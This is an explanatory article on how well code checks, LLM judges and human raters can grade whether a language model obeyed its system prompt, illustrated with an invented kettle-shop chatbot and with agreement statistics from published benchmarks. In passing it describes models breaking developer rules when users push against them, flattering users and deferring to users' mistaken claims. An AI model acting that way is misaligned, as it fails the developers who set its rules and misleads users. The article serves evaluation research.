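# How reliably can we grade whether a language model obeyed its system prompt?

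## What a grader of system-prompt adherence has to decide

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer gives a language model before the user's first message. Companies that build products on a general-purpose model use system prompts to set the model's topics, tone and reply format, and to specify what it must never do. The instructions apply to the whole conversation and override any conflicting instructions the user gives later. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented the company's public rules for its models, gives the developer's message this precedence. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out that nobody programs this precedence into a model. Models learn it in training, and they learn it imperfectly.

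To benchmark system-prompt adherence, researchers give a model a system prompt, send it user messages, and pass each response to a grader, which decides whether the response followed the instructions. The published score summarizes those decisions, so it includes the grader's mistakes. A grader that wrongly fails one in ten compliant responses will give 90% to a model that never broke a rule.

### A shop assistant with four rules

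Suppose a kitchen shop puts a chatbot on its website. The developer's system prompt contains four constraints, each a requirement that a response can satisfy or violate. The chatbot must never write the word "cheap", must discuss only the shop's products, must keep every reply under 80 words, and must stay courteous.

The shop is invented, but published tests use similar rules. About half of the 239 handwritten test cases of Mu and colleagues add a list of banned words to a realistic system prompt. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tests rules about forbidden words and permitted topics. *OctoBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding assistants, includes a word limit in the system prompt that conflicts with what the user wants.

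Suppose a customer writes: "Is your kettle cheap, yes or no? Or should I just get the supermarket's?" Response A is: "Our lowest-priced kettle is the Aldo, at £18, and it comes with a two-year guarantee. I can't speak for other shops, but I would gladly compare it with the rest of our range for you." Response B is: "Yes, it's cheap. The supermarket sells one for less, but it leaks. Get ours."

| Constraint | Response A | Response B | What settles it |
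|---|---|---|---|
| Never write "cheap" | Satisfied | Violated | Code that searches for the word |
| Under 80 words | Satisfied (35 words) | Satisfied (14 words) | Code that counts words |
| Only the shop's products | Satisfied, on most readings | Violated | Judgment |
| Courteous | Satisfied | Arguable | Judgment |

The customer's message makes this a conflict case, meaning a test in which the user, or the output of a tool the model has called, asks for something the system prompt forbids. A grader has to catch violations whether the request is direct or indirect. McCauley and colleagues write some user messages that ask outright for a forbidden word and others that only invite it, such as a request for "a couple of examples" when the system prompt bans the word "example".

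A control case keeps the constraint and removes the conflict. For example, the same customer might ask which kettle suits a small kitchen. Controls catch models that pass conflict cases by being useless. The reply "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" avoids the word "cheap", is only seven words long, mentions no rival and is polite. Controls also help explain failures. In McCauley and colleagues' tests of conflicts between a user and a system prompt, 32 model configurations averaged 96.6% on controls and 84.6% on conflict cases, so they failed mostly when there was a conflict.

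*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) separates the causes of failure more finely. Its benchmark tests each of 41 pairs of incompatible constraints under four conditions: one constraint in the system prompt alone, one in the user message alone, one in each message, and both in the user message. If a model cannot write in the required style even when nothing conflicts with the system prompt, its failure under conflict is weak evidence of whose instructions it ranks higher.

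Adherence is also narrower than quality. If the Aldo costs £28, response A satisfies all four constraints but still misleads the customer. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026), a benchmark for models that read images, therefore scores each response twice, once for whether it followed the system prompt and once for whether the answer was still correct.

### Three kinds of grader, two kinds of mistake

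A programmatic check is code that applies a fixed rule, such as a word count. An LLM judge is a language model that receives the response and the constraint and returns a verdict, usually by answering a rubric item, which is a single yes-or-no question such as "Does the reply discuss only products that the shop sells?" A human grader can answer the same question, but more slowly and at greater cost. Benchmarks often combine these kinds of grader. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) even splits a single constraint between two of them. When a system prompt demands an abstract of at least 100 words, a language model finds the abstract and code counts the words.

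The right grader for a constraint depends on what someone must know to check it. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) sorts instructions by whether a true answer exists. Word limits and formats have one that anyone can find by looking at the text. Other instructions have a true answer that takes reading comprehension to find, such as a requirement that a reply stick to supplied facts. The shop's topic rule is mostly of this kind. Tone and style have no universal ground truth. Mu and colleagues include only rules with an objective pass or fail, such as "respond only in English", and exclude general instructions to be humorous. The shop's courtesy rule would probably be excluded too. This makes grading easier, but the shop then can't use the score to check whether replies are courteous.

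A grader that sees only the reply cannot check whether a model obeyed some instructions. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) gives the example of an instruction to read each file individually. A model that skims the files can produce the same text as one that reads them one by one. Similarly, if the shop told its assistant to consult the stock list before quoting a price, the sentence about the £18 kettle would be no evidence of whether it had done so. The grader would need a log of what the model did.

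Every grader can make two kinds of error. A false pass is a violation that the grader marks as compliant, as when a judge passes response B because it finds the remark about the supermarket's kettle relevant to the sale. A false fail is a compliant response that the grader marks as a violation. For example, a program that searches for the letters "cheap" would fail a polite reply saying that the Cheapside branch has the kettle in stock. False passes raise the model's score and false fails lower it, so the two can cancel out and the total can look plausible even though the verdicts behind it are wrong.

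To count such errors, researchers need a gold label for each response, a verdict they treat as correct, usually from human raters. Even with gold labels, the percentage of correct judgments can be misleading. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) collected human labels for 653 constraints, of which 555 were "yes". A judge that always answered "yes" would be right 85% of the time but would never catch a violation, so researchers also report Cohen's kappa or balanced accuracy.

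### From verdicts to scores

A benchmark with thousands of verdicts needs a rule for combining them. *SysBench* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines three rates that show how much the results depend on that rule. It has 500 system prompts, each with a conversation of five user messages. For each message, human annotators wrote a checklist of the constraints that apply, 2.38 on average, and an LLM judge marks whether each one is satisfied.

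Take one session with $n$ turns, where turn $j$ has $c_j$ relevant constraints, and let $s_{jk}$ be 1 if the response in turn $j$ satisfies its $k$-th constraint and 0 if it does not. Then

$$\text{CSR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{1}{c_j}\sum_{k=1}^{c_j}s_{jk}, \qquad \text{ISR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\prod_{k=1}^{c_j}s_{jk}, \qquad \text{SSR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{a=1}^{n}\prod_{j=1}^{a}\prod_{k=1}^{c_j}s_{jk}.$$

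The constraint satisfaction rate (CSR) is the average share of constraints satisfied per turn. The instruction satisfaction rate (ISR) is the share of turns in which the response satisfies every constraint. The session stability rate (SSR) is the share of turns before the first failure. The benchmark's score is the average over all sessions.

Suppose the shop's customer sends three messages, and the checklist for each reply has two items, the ban on "cheap" and the word limit. The assistant's only violation is writing "cheap" in its second reply.

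- CSR: the turns score 1, 1/2 and 1, which average to 5/6.
- ISR: turns one and three are clean, so the rate is 2/3.
- SSR: the unbroken run ends after turn one, so the rate is 1/3.

One slip lowers the first rate by a sixth and the last, session stability (SSR), by two thirds. Only SSR depends on which turn the slip occurs in. It would be 2/3 if the slip came in turn three and 0 if it came in turn one.

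Grading errors compound in the same way. If a model obeys perfectly for five turns with two constraints per turn, and the grader wrongly fails 5% of constraints independently, the expected CSR is 95%, the ISR is about 90% (0.95²), and the SSR is about 74%. The drop is smaller if the errors cluster in a few sessions. A grader that seems accurate on individual constraints can therefore make a faultless model appear to lose track of its instructions in long conversations.

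The choice of rate also affects published scores and rankings. In tests by Qin and colleagues, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 87.1% on CSR, 76.4% on ISR and 54.4% on SSR. It scored higher than GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, on CSR but very slightly lower on ISR, even though both rates were calculated from the same verdicts.

Metrics with the same name can also use different formulas. Qi and colleagues also report a "CSR", but they pool all constraints before dividing, so a message with many constraints counts for more. If the shop's second turn had four constraints and the assistant broke one, the first formula would give 11/12 and the pooled one 7/8.

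### Why a careful reader can hesitate

Even a careful grader often can't decide whether $s_{jk}$ is 1 or 0, because the constraint doesn't determine which. All of the arithmetic above assumes that each $s_{jk}$ has one of these values and that a careful grader could identify it.

Graders disagree most often over wording. Response A says "I can't speak for other shops". Most people would say this doesn't discuss anything other than the shop's products, but a strict reader could say it does without being wrong. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) found the same problem on a large scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They gave three leading models the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec and had each judge whether the same 5,000 responses complied. Any two of the models agreed on only 67.5% to 76.8% of the responses. In one case, a response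 declined to reveal a bank's loan-approval algorithm and offered a simplified teaching example instead. One judge passed it as educational, while another failed it for lacking a disclaimer that it was not professional financial advice. The researchers checked such disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations of the text rather than carelessness. Judges should disagree less often about four rules for a kettle shop, because the study deliberately used scenarios where values conflict and the Model Spec is a long document of principles.

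Benchmark designers can remove the vaguest constraints. *SEQUOR* (2026) describes a filter that counts a constraint as non-subjective only if three LLM judges all agree in at least 70% of the tasks tried, so the judges may still disagree on up to 30% of them. Designers can also specify what counts as following a constraint. For *VCIFBench* (2026), three annotators worked from a codebook with examples on either side of each important boundary, and all three gave the same verdict on 96% of 630 constraints. This can remove much of the vagueness, but the graders then apply a more exact rule than the one in the prompt, and the model under test may have followed a different reasonable reading.

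Even when an instruction's wording is exact, a grader has to decide whether a reply must also serve its purpose. If the assistant writes "c h e a p" with spaces, or calls the kettle "bargain-bin stuff", it obeys the letter of the shop's ban but probably defeats its purpose. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI's October 2026 revision of its Model Spec requires models to understand what developers and users intend instead of simply following instructions literally. A grader that checks only the letter will pass the "bargain-bin" reply, and will sometimes mark down a model for doing what the revised spec requires.

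A grader also has to decide how to treat a reply that almost complies, such as one that narrowly misses a word limit. Some annotators of *Multi-SFT* (2026), a collection of training data in five languages, forgave small deviations from constraints such as writing only in lowercase, and others did not. One remedy is a finer scale. The code in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) scores formatting and vocabulary constraints from 0.0 to 1.0, and Lee and colleagues allow "partial" as well as "yes" and "no". But someone still has to decide what deserves partial credit. In one example from Lee and colleagues, the prompt asks for two sentences without the letter "e", and the response is "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." The first sentence complies, but the second has an "e" in three words. The gold label is "no", which makes sense if a single "e" breaks the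 rule, but a reader could reasonably argue for partial credit because one of the two sentences complies.

When a rule is conditional, a grader must first decide whether it applied. Qi and colleagues estimate that about 42.6% of constraints in real applications are conditional. Suppose the shop adds a fifth rule, that the assistant must give the returns address whenever a customer complains. If a reply omits the address, a grader who can't see the customer's message can't tell whether the omission was correct. Shergadwala calls this problem "counterfactual blindness" and avoids it by leaving conditional rules out of the study. Seeing the message helps, but not always, because a message like "It's a bit loud" might be a complaint or small talk.

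Some benchmarks decide separately whether a constraint was triggered. Qi and colleagues check this first and drop the constraint from the score if it wasn't. The judge prompt in *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026), a study of memory in AI agents, includes "n/a" as an option alongside "applied" and "violated". Dropping an untriggered constraint can give a very different score from counting it as satisfied. If customers complain in two conversations out of ten and the assistant omits the address both times, its score on the rule is 0% when the grader excludes the other eight conversations and 80% when it counts them as passes.

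Rules can also conflict. A sample system prompt from Qin and colleagues tells a policy adviser to name a specific policy or regulation in every output and to refuse, in a serious tone, any question that mentions tax evasion. When the user asks about the penalties for tax evasion, the benchmark's reference answer is a serious refusal that names no regulation. A grader that applied the first rule to every reply would fail that answer. The annotators who write the checklist for that turn decide whether the first rule applies, before any model has answered.

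## Human raters and how agreement with them is measured

Gold labels usually come from people, so a grader's published accuracy is the rate at which it agrees with a specific group of raters. If those raters misread a constraint or miscount the words, a grader that judges the response correctly is marked wrong. A figure such as "94% agreement with humans" means little unless we know how the raters worked, how often they agree with each other, and how many of the responses broke a rule.

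### How people make the labels

Researchers can pay a few experts or many cheaper raters. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) compared the two using a benchmark of 500 ordinary instructions, divided into 2,250 yes-or-no questions. Experts in language processing were the most accurate, but slow and expensive. Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, cost less and were less accurate. Experts usually also supply the reference verdicts against which accuracy is measured, so some of the crowd workers' mistakes may be reasonable readings that the experts didn't share.

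Crowd workers also tend to work fast. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), online participants earned £0.60 for reading a prompt and two chatbot responses and marking the errors in each. Median pay across the experiments was more than £13 an hour, so a typical participant probably spent under three minutes on each pair. That is plenty of time to check a two-sentence reply against the kettle shop's four rules, but it is tight for a long system prompt. Mu and colleagues counted an average of 5.1 checkable rules in the real system prompts they collected.

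Experts also need time, mostly for training. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024) describes its error definitions as clear enough to apply without further guidance. Each annotator still received nine pages of instructions with examples, five difficult practice cases for each of three datasets, and detailed comments on their work. Annotators who made major mistakes got five more cases. Training everyone took about two weeks.

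Agreement also depends on the form of the question. Three experts rated the same *InFoBench* responses twice, first with an overall score from 1 to 5 and then with the yes-or-no questions, so that the detailed checking couldn't influence the overall score. They agreed more on the yes-or-no questions, especially for the harder instructions, probably partly because Qin and colleagues allowed no partial credit. If one hotel review out of ten runs to a second sentence, the answer to "Is each review just one sentence long?" is no. Splitting an instruction into questions doesn't make vague words precise, though. One of the easier items asks whether a questionnaire is "helpful", and Qin and colleagues concede that raters would struggle to agree on what that means.

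Raters have to work independently, because two people who confer will agree even if the constraint is unclear. Researchers then settle disagreements in different ways. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), at least three annotators without specialist knowledge checked each piece of model reasoning, and the researchers used the majority label. *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (2020), which concerns factual errors in computer-written text, describes using the written guidelines to settle disagreements. Some annotators had marked a wrong score such as "30-20" as one error when both numbers were wrong, but the guidelines counted that as two, so the researchers kept the annotation that followed the guidelines.

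That second method separates slips from different interpretations of a rule, while majority voting treats both as noise. A rater who counts one error instead of two has made a slip, and someone can correct it by pointing to the rule. A rater who thinks "I can't speak for other shops" breaks the shop's topic rule has interpreted the rule differently, and taking more care won't change that. Voting can also preserve slips. If an 81-word reply breaks the shop's limit but two of three raters judge the length by eye and pass it, their error becomes the gold label.

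Long conversations probably make rater errors more likely, since a rater judging the fifth reply has to keep the system prompt and four earlier exchanges in mind. Letting raters stop early can reduce this load. The annotators in the reasoning study read step by step and skipped everything after the first mistake. For system prompts, stopping there would be enough to calculate the session stability rate but not the constraint satisfaction rate, which also needs a verdict on every later turn.

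### Four ways to measure agreement

Suppose a human and a grader have marked the same $N$ responses. Let $a$ be the number that both pass, $b$ the number that the human passes and the grader fails, $c$ the number that the human fails and the grader passes, and $d$ the number that both fail. If the human's verdict is the gold label, $b$ is the number of false fails and $c$ is the number of false passes.

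The agreement rate is the share of responses on which the two verdicts match:

$$A = \frac{a+d}{N}.$$

Cohen's kappa corrects this for chance. It first works out how often the two would agree if each kept their own pass rate but handed out verdicts at random:

$$E = \frac{(a+b)(a+c) + (c+d)(b+d)}{N^2}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{A-E}{1-E}.$$

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Gwet's AC1 has the same structure but a different estimate of chance, calculated from the average of the two pass rates, $q$:

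$$q = \frac{2a+b+c}{2N}, \qquad G = 2q(1-q), \qquad \text{AC1} = \frac{A-G}{1-G}.$$

Balanced accuracy treats the human verdict as correct. It averages the share of compliant responses that the grader passes and the share of violations that it catches:

$$\text{BA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a}{a+b} + \frac{d}{c+d}\right).$$

These measures can give very different impressions of the same grader. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, studied how language models represent what they are about to do. They extracted short descriptions from a model's internal activity and had an LLM judge decide whether each one matched the code that the model went on to write. The task has nothing to do with system prompts, but the judge's verdict has the same yes-or-no form. To validate it, 12 people labeled 130 of the descriptions. They answered "yes" to 122 and gave some other answer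 to eight. GPT-5, an OpenAI model that served as a second judge, gave these verdicts on the same 130:

| | GPT-5: yes | GPT-5: not yes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: yes | 121 | 1 | 122 |
| Human: not yes | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Total | 128 | 2 | 130 |

The human and GPT-5 agreed on 122 of 130 items, or 93.8%, which is only slightly above chance. The human's verdict was "yes" on 93.8% of the items and GPT-5's was "yes" on 98.5%, so random verdicts at those rates would agree on $(122 \times 128 + 8 \times 2)/130^2$, or 92.5%, of the items. Kappa is therefore $(0.938 - 0.925)/(1 - 0.925)$, or about 0.18. GPT-5's verdict was "no" on one of the eight items that the human marked "no".

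The next table adds the main judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and an imaginary judge that answers "yes" to everything. Sen Sharma and colleagues report the agreement rates and kappas of the two real judges, and the other values can be calculated from their counts.

| Judge | Negatives caught | Agreement rate | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 8 | 96.2% | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
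| GPT-5 | 1 of 8 | 93.8% | 0.18 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Always "yes" | 0 of 8 | 93.8% | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.50 |

GPT-5 has the same agreement rate as a judge that never reads the item, and AC1 doesn't separate them either. When nearly all verdicts are "yes", AC1's estimate of chance agreement is small (7% for GPT-5, compared with 92.5% for kappa), so AC1 barely corrects the raw rate.

Shergadwala nevertheless prefers AC1 to kappa, with good reason in his setting, where he measures whether a judge repeats its own verdict when it grades the same response many times. If the judge answers "yes" in all 20 of 20 runs, $A$ and $E$ are both 1 and kappa is undefined (0/0). If one or two verdicts differ, kappa can drop steeply even though the verdicts are almost perfectly stable, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. AC1 avoids both problems, so it is a reasonable measure of a judge's consistency, but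 it is a poor measure of whether the judge detects violations.

Kappa has its own weakness, because it drops when violations are rare even if the judge is just as accurate on each kind of response. A judge that correctly grades 95% of compliant responses and 95% of violations has a kappa of 0.90 if half the responses are violations. If 2% are, its kappa is 0.41, because most of the responses it marks as violations are then compliant. Its balanced accuracy is 0.95 in both samples.

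This stability is the main argument of Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*. They add that kappa was designed for two raters of equal standing, whereas someone testing a judge wants to know how often it is right. Their case for balanced accuracy rests on what an imperfect judge does to a comparison between models. Suppose a model's true violation rate is $x$, and the judge catches a share $t$ of violations and wrongly fails a share $f$ of compliant responses. The measured violation rate is

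$$y = t\,x + f\,(1-x) = f + (t-f)\,x.$$

The measured difference between two models' rates is $t-f$ times the true difference. This factor, known as Youden's J, equals $2\,\text{BA} - 1$, where BA is the judge's balanced accuracy. A judge with a balanced accuracy of 0.8 therefore shrinks every difference to 60% of its true size, and one with a balanced accuracy of 0.5 removes the differences altogether.

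In one real example from Collot and colleagues, 83 of 1,000 labeled responses are violations. Judge A catches 63 violations and wrongly flags 133 compliant responses. Judge B catches 47 and wrongly flags 69. B has the higher agreement rate, 89.5% against 84.7%, but A has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 against 0.75. A true gap of ten percentage points between two models would appear as about six points under A and five under B. Collot and colleagues then simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Choosing the judge with the highest balanced accuracy identified the one that ranked models most accurately 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% when choosing by agreement rate. The simulation did not include kappa.

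Their argument is convincing for comparing models, but many readers also take a benchmark score at face value, and the judge with higher balanced accuracy can give a less accurate score. In the same example, the true violation rate is 8.3%. Judge A would report 19.6% and judge B 11.6%, so B gives a better estimate of how often a chatbot breaks its rules. Publishing the two rates that balanced accuracy averages is therefore useful, since they also show whether a judge's errors push scores up or down.

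Balanced accuracy is also unreliable with small samples. Half of it depends on the violations alone, and Sen Sharma and colleagues had only eight. If a model catches one of eight, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate runs from nearly zero to 53%. If it catches six, the interval runs from 35% to 97%. The evidence favors Claude over GPT-5 on this task, but how good Claude is remains very uncertain.

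### How often human raters agree

The same measures apply to two humans, and kappa is well suited to this case because neither rater is the authority. Lee and colleagues had three annotators independently label a tenth of the instances in *MCJudgeBench* and report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.88. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters by comparing the average agreement between pairs with the agreement that the overall mix of labels would produce by chance. Cohen's kappa for individual pairs of annotators ranged from 0.81 to 0.93.

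By a common convention, a kappa above 0.8 counts as almost perfect agreement, but the sample is small. A tenth of the 141 instructions is about 14, which contain roughly 65 constraints in total. If the subset resembled the whole benchmark, only about ten of those constraints had a label other than "yes". One more disagreement between a pair of raters would lower their kappa by about 0.06. Lee and colleagues also warn that "partial" is hard to tell from the neighboring labels in borderline cases.

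Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, studied rules that sound harder to judge. Their benchmark checks chatbots against a code of conduct that forbids, for example, flattering users or claiming to have had personal experiences. The models receive no system prompt, but the raters' task is the same as in tests of adherence. They read one response and decide whether it breaks one rule. Six annotators worked in three pairs, and each pair labeled 30 responses. Paired annotators agreed on 80 of the 90 responses (88.9%, kappa 0.76). The benchmark's judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the annotators in 86.7% of 180 comparisons (kappa 0.71).

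Huang and colleagues conclude that the judge is about as consistent with people as people are with each other. The numbers support that, but the comparison favors the judge. When two annotators disagree on a yes-or-no question, the judge must match one of them, whatever it answers. The ten disputed responses therefore gave it 10 matches out of 20. The other 146 matches came from the 80 undisputed responses, where the judge agreed with both annotators on 73 (91%) and with neither on seven. Because of the disputes, no judge could have scored above 94.4% overall.

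Agreement varied widely among the annotators. Kappa was 0.93 for one pair and 0.63 for another. In the first group, both annotators labeled the same 30 responses, but the judge agreed with one on 90% of them and with the other on 76.7%. A validation study that used only one of these annotators would have made the judge look either excellent or mediocre, depending on which one it used.

A second study by the same team, with 180 new responses, shows how much depends on the rule. Pairs of annotators again labeled everything, with 20 responses for each of nine rules. Overall the two humans agreed on 86.7% of responses, and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with a human in 82.2% of comparisons. These are five of the nine:

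| Behavior that the rule forbids | Two humans agree | Judge agrees with a human |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing personal experiences | 95% | 97.5% |
| Using "we" as if it were human | 95% | 87.5% |
| Flattering the user | 90% | 70% |
| Deferring to the user's mistaken claims | 80% | 70% |
| Casual speech put on to seem human | 75% | 82.5% |

With 20 responses per rule, one disagreement changes the human agreement rate by five points, so small differences between rules aren't meaningful. The flattery result stands out even in a sample this small. The two humans disagreed on only two of the 20 responses, though flattery seems like a matter of taste, and the judge contradicted them on five of the 18 they agreed on. People may share a sense of what counts as excessive praise that is hard to put into a rubric. If so, people might be able to grade the kettle shop's courtesy rule well even if an LLM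 judge would probably do it poorly.

In the last row, by contrast, the humans disagreed on five of the 20 responses. The judge agreed with them more often than they agreed with each other, though it wasn't a better rater than they were. The five disputes limited its possible agreement with the humans to 87.5%, and it came close to that by matching 14 of the 15 undisputed labels.

Constraints about exact numbers are at the other extreme, because they leave people little to interpret. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) tested six ways of telling a model to write an exact number of words. Five annotators read instructions of each kind and judged whether they demanded exactly that number. At least 90% of the judgments for each wording were yes. All five annotators said yes to two of the wordings, but models obeyed one of them 12.2 percentage points less often than the other. For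 that pair, at least, the models' failures can't be excused as another reasonable reading of the instructions.

Raters can agree very well when a rule is concrete and their instructions are thorough, as the annotators of *VCIFBench* did with their codebook. For rules about manner, two careful raters often disagree on one response in ten, and sometimes on one in four. If a judge agrees with a single rater 98% of the time on such rules, it has probably learned that rater's habits or graded mostly easy cases.

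### What three published figures can support

Builders of system-prompt benchmarks usually justify their LLM judge with a single figure for its agreement with humans. *SysBench* reports that GPT-4o was over 94% consistent with human evaluations, but the paper's main text doesn't give the number of responses, raters or violations behind this figure. Twenty-one trained annotators selected and refined the benchmark's system prompts, and experts checked the data in several rounds, which improves the checklists but provides no evidence about the judge's verdicts.

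The meaning of 94% agreement also depends on which model's responses the humans graded. GPT-4o satisfied about 87% of constraints and Qwen2-7B, a small open model, about 47%, so a grader that passed everything would agree with humans at those rates. If humans and the judge passed equal shares, 94% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.73 for GPT-4o's responses and 0.88 for Qwen2-7B's. And 94% agreement on single constraints could mean only about 86% agreement on whole turns.

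Mu and colleagues labeled 134 responses from their benchmark, *RealGuardrails*, and GPT-4o's verdicts matched 94% of their labels, leaving about eight disagreements. If the 134 were a random sample, the true agreement rate could plausibly be between 89% and 97%. At the lower end, the judge would be wrong on one response in nine, an error rate larger than the gap between many neighboring models on a leaderboard. The judge also uses a separate prompt for each of the benchmark's 14 system prompts, so 134 responses spread evenly would leave fewer than ten to test each judge prompt.

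Mu and colleagues wrote the judge's prompts, marked the relevant rules in them by hand, and labeled the responses themselves. They know best what they meant by each rule, so their labels should contain few slips. But they had also given the judge their reading of the rules, so the 94% agreement shows that the judge applied that reading, not that the developers who wrote the original prompts would agree with it. Mu and colleagues also added a rule to every prompt that the assistant must stay on task, and people can easily disagree about what is off task.

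They also give no count of violations where they report the 94% agreement, and the same rate could reflect quite different judge performance. Suppose 27 of the 134 responses were violations. If all eight disagreements were false passes, the judge caught only 19 of the 27 violations, its balanced accuracy was 0.85, and the measured pass rate would be 86% when the true rate was 80%. If all eight were false fails, the judge caught every violation, its balanced accuracy was 0.96, and the measured pass rate would be 74%.

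The most impressive figure comes from McCauley and colleagues, whose judge for *IH-Benchmark*, GPT 5.6 Terra, matched human pass-or-fail labels on all 300 responses they checked. This result applies only to the 1,103 of the benchmark's 2,688 scenarios that an LLM judge grades, since code grades the rest.

A judge that makes no errors on a random sample of $n$ responses could still have a true error rate as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 responses, the limit is about 1%. But the same model acts as five judges, each with its own instructions for a different kind of rule, and each was tested on 60 responses, so the limit for any one judge is about 5%.

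Those limits would hold for a random sample, but the team deliberately chose equal numbers from each level of the judges' scales. Each judge sorts responses into four levels, such as "no violation", "borderline", "partial violation" and "clear violation", and the team checked 15 responses per level. In the benchmark's actual runs, the judge that looks for disparagement of the client's brand found a partial or clear violation in only about 3% of conflict cases, so 60 random responses would have contained about two. The team's sample had 30, which made it a much better test of the judge on the cases where mistakes are likely.

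This sample is a weaker check on the most common verdict. About 95% of the brand judge's verdicts were "no violation", but if the levels in the sample were the ones the judge assigned, only 15 of the sampled responses had that verdict. With no errors in 15, the true error rate could still be as high as 18%. A rate that high is very unlikely on these easier cases, given how well the judge did on the difficult ones. But if even 3% of the "no violation" verdicts were wrong, the benchmark would have missed about as many violations of this rule as it found, and a sample of 15 would usually include none of the missed ones.

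The number of labeled violations therefore matters more than the total number of labeled responses. To show by the same standard that a judge catches at least 95% of violations, researchers need about 60 confirmed violations and no misses. If only 3% of responses are violations, finding 60 would take a random sample of about 2,000. Choosing responses that are likely to be violations takes much less labeling. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* drew 85% of its sample from reasoning that had led to a wrong answer, and reported results separately for right and wrong answers. Lee and colleagues used a small model to write the responses in *MCJudgeBench* because stronger models break too few constraints.

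In an enriched sample, the overall agreement rate reflects a mix of responses that no real run would produce. The catch rate and the false-fail rate carry over better to real runs, as long as the violations in the sample resemble the ones models commit. A team that picked only blatant violations would get a high catch rate but learn little about less obvious cases such as "I can't speak for other shops".

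## Programmatic checks

Code can check two of the kettle shop's four rules, the ban on "cheap" and the word limit, without a human rater or an LLM judge. It always gives the same reply the same grade, and it can grade thousands of replies in seconds. But a check that mishandles one kind of reply will mishandle every reply of that kind, from every model, until someone notices.

### From a reply to a verdict

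This short Python program grades both rules:

```python
import re

def follows_rules(reply):
    text = reply.lower().replace("*", "")               # normalize
    has_banned_word = re.search(r"\bcheap\b", text)     # match
    word_count = len(text.split())                      # count
    return not has_banned_word and 0 < word_count < 80  # combine
```

The program first normalizes the text by converting it to lowercase and deleting asterisks, which models use to mark bold text, so that these differences don't affect the verdict. Next it searches for "cheap" as a whole word (the `\b` on each side marks a word's edge), then splits the text at the spaces and counts the pieces. The last line passes a reply only if the banned word is absent and the count is between 1 and 79. Response A passes with 35 words, while Response B fails because it begins "Yes, it's cheap".

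The programmer has to make choices that the system prompt leaves open. A program that matches only whole words won't fail a reply for mentioning the Cheapside branch, but it will also miss "cheaper" and "cheapest", which the developer probably wanted to ban. A program that splits at spaces counts 35 words in response A, but one that counts every unbroken run of letters or digits finds 38, because it counts "lowest-priced", "two-year" and "can't" as two words each. A reply near the word limit could therefore pass one program and fail the other.

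Suppose the assistant answers, "I'd rather not use the word 'cheap', but the Aldo is our lowest-priced kettle." The program fails this reply, which is literally correct because the shop's rule forbids ever writing the word. But if the developer only meant to stop the assistant from calling products cheap, this is a false fail, because the assistant quoted the word while declining to use it. Such replies occur mostly in conflict cases, where the customer has just asked for the word, so this error can exaggerate how badly a model handles conflict.

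The opposite error, a false pass, occurs when the assistant calls the kettle "bargain-bin stuff". The developer could add that phrase to the list, but the list would still miss many other ways to disparage a kettle.

### Strict and loose scoring

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced *IFEval*, a set of 541 prompts that many later code-based tests build on. Each prompt contains at least one instruction that code can verify. The 25 kinds of instruction include word counts, forbidden words, a fixed closing phrase and output in JSON, a standard data format. The instructions are all in the user's message, so the original benchmark doesn't test whether a model obeys its system prompt.

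Simple text matching wrongly failed some good responses. If the instruction is to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the sentence in bold, the asterisks break the match. Zhou and colleagues therefore report two scores. The strict score applies the check to the response as written. The loose score applies it to eight versions and accepts the response if any of them passes:

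$$v_{\text{loose}}(r) = \max_{t=1,\dots,8} v\big(T_t(r)\big),$$

where $v$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and $T_t(r)$ is the $t$-th version of response $r$. The versions come from three edits that the code can apply in any combination: deleting the asterisks, deleting the first line (to skip openings like "Sure, here it is:") and deleting the last line (to skip "Hope it helps."). One version is the unedited response, so the loose score is never lower than the strict one. Counting prompts on which a model followed every instruction, loose scoring added 2.4 percentage points for GPT-4 and 3.9 for PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model.

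Zhou and colleagues warn that loose scoring can also pass responses that break a word limit. An 84-word reply from the shop's assistant would pass if its last line were a six-word pleasantry. The problem is worse with bans. If the assistant writes "Yes, it's cheap!" on the first line and the details below, deleting that line removes the only violation, although the customer has already read it. Loose scoring therefore makes much more sense for rules about what a response must contain or end with than for rules about what it must avoid.

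### Moving the rules into the system prompt

Mu and colleagues turned *IFEval* into a test of system prompts, *System-IFEval*, by moving the constraints into the system message and leaving the basic task in the user's message. They found that a model good at following constraints from a user isn't always good at following them from a system prompt. However, *System-IFEval* contains no cases where the constraints conflict with the task.

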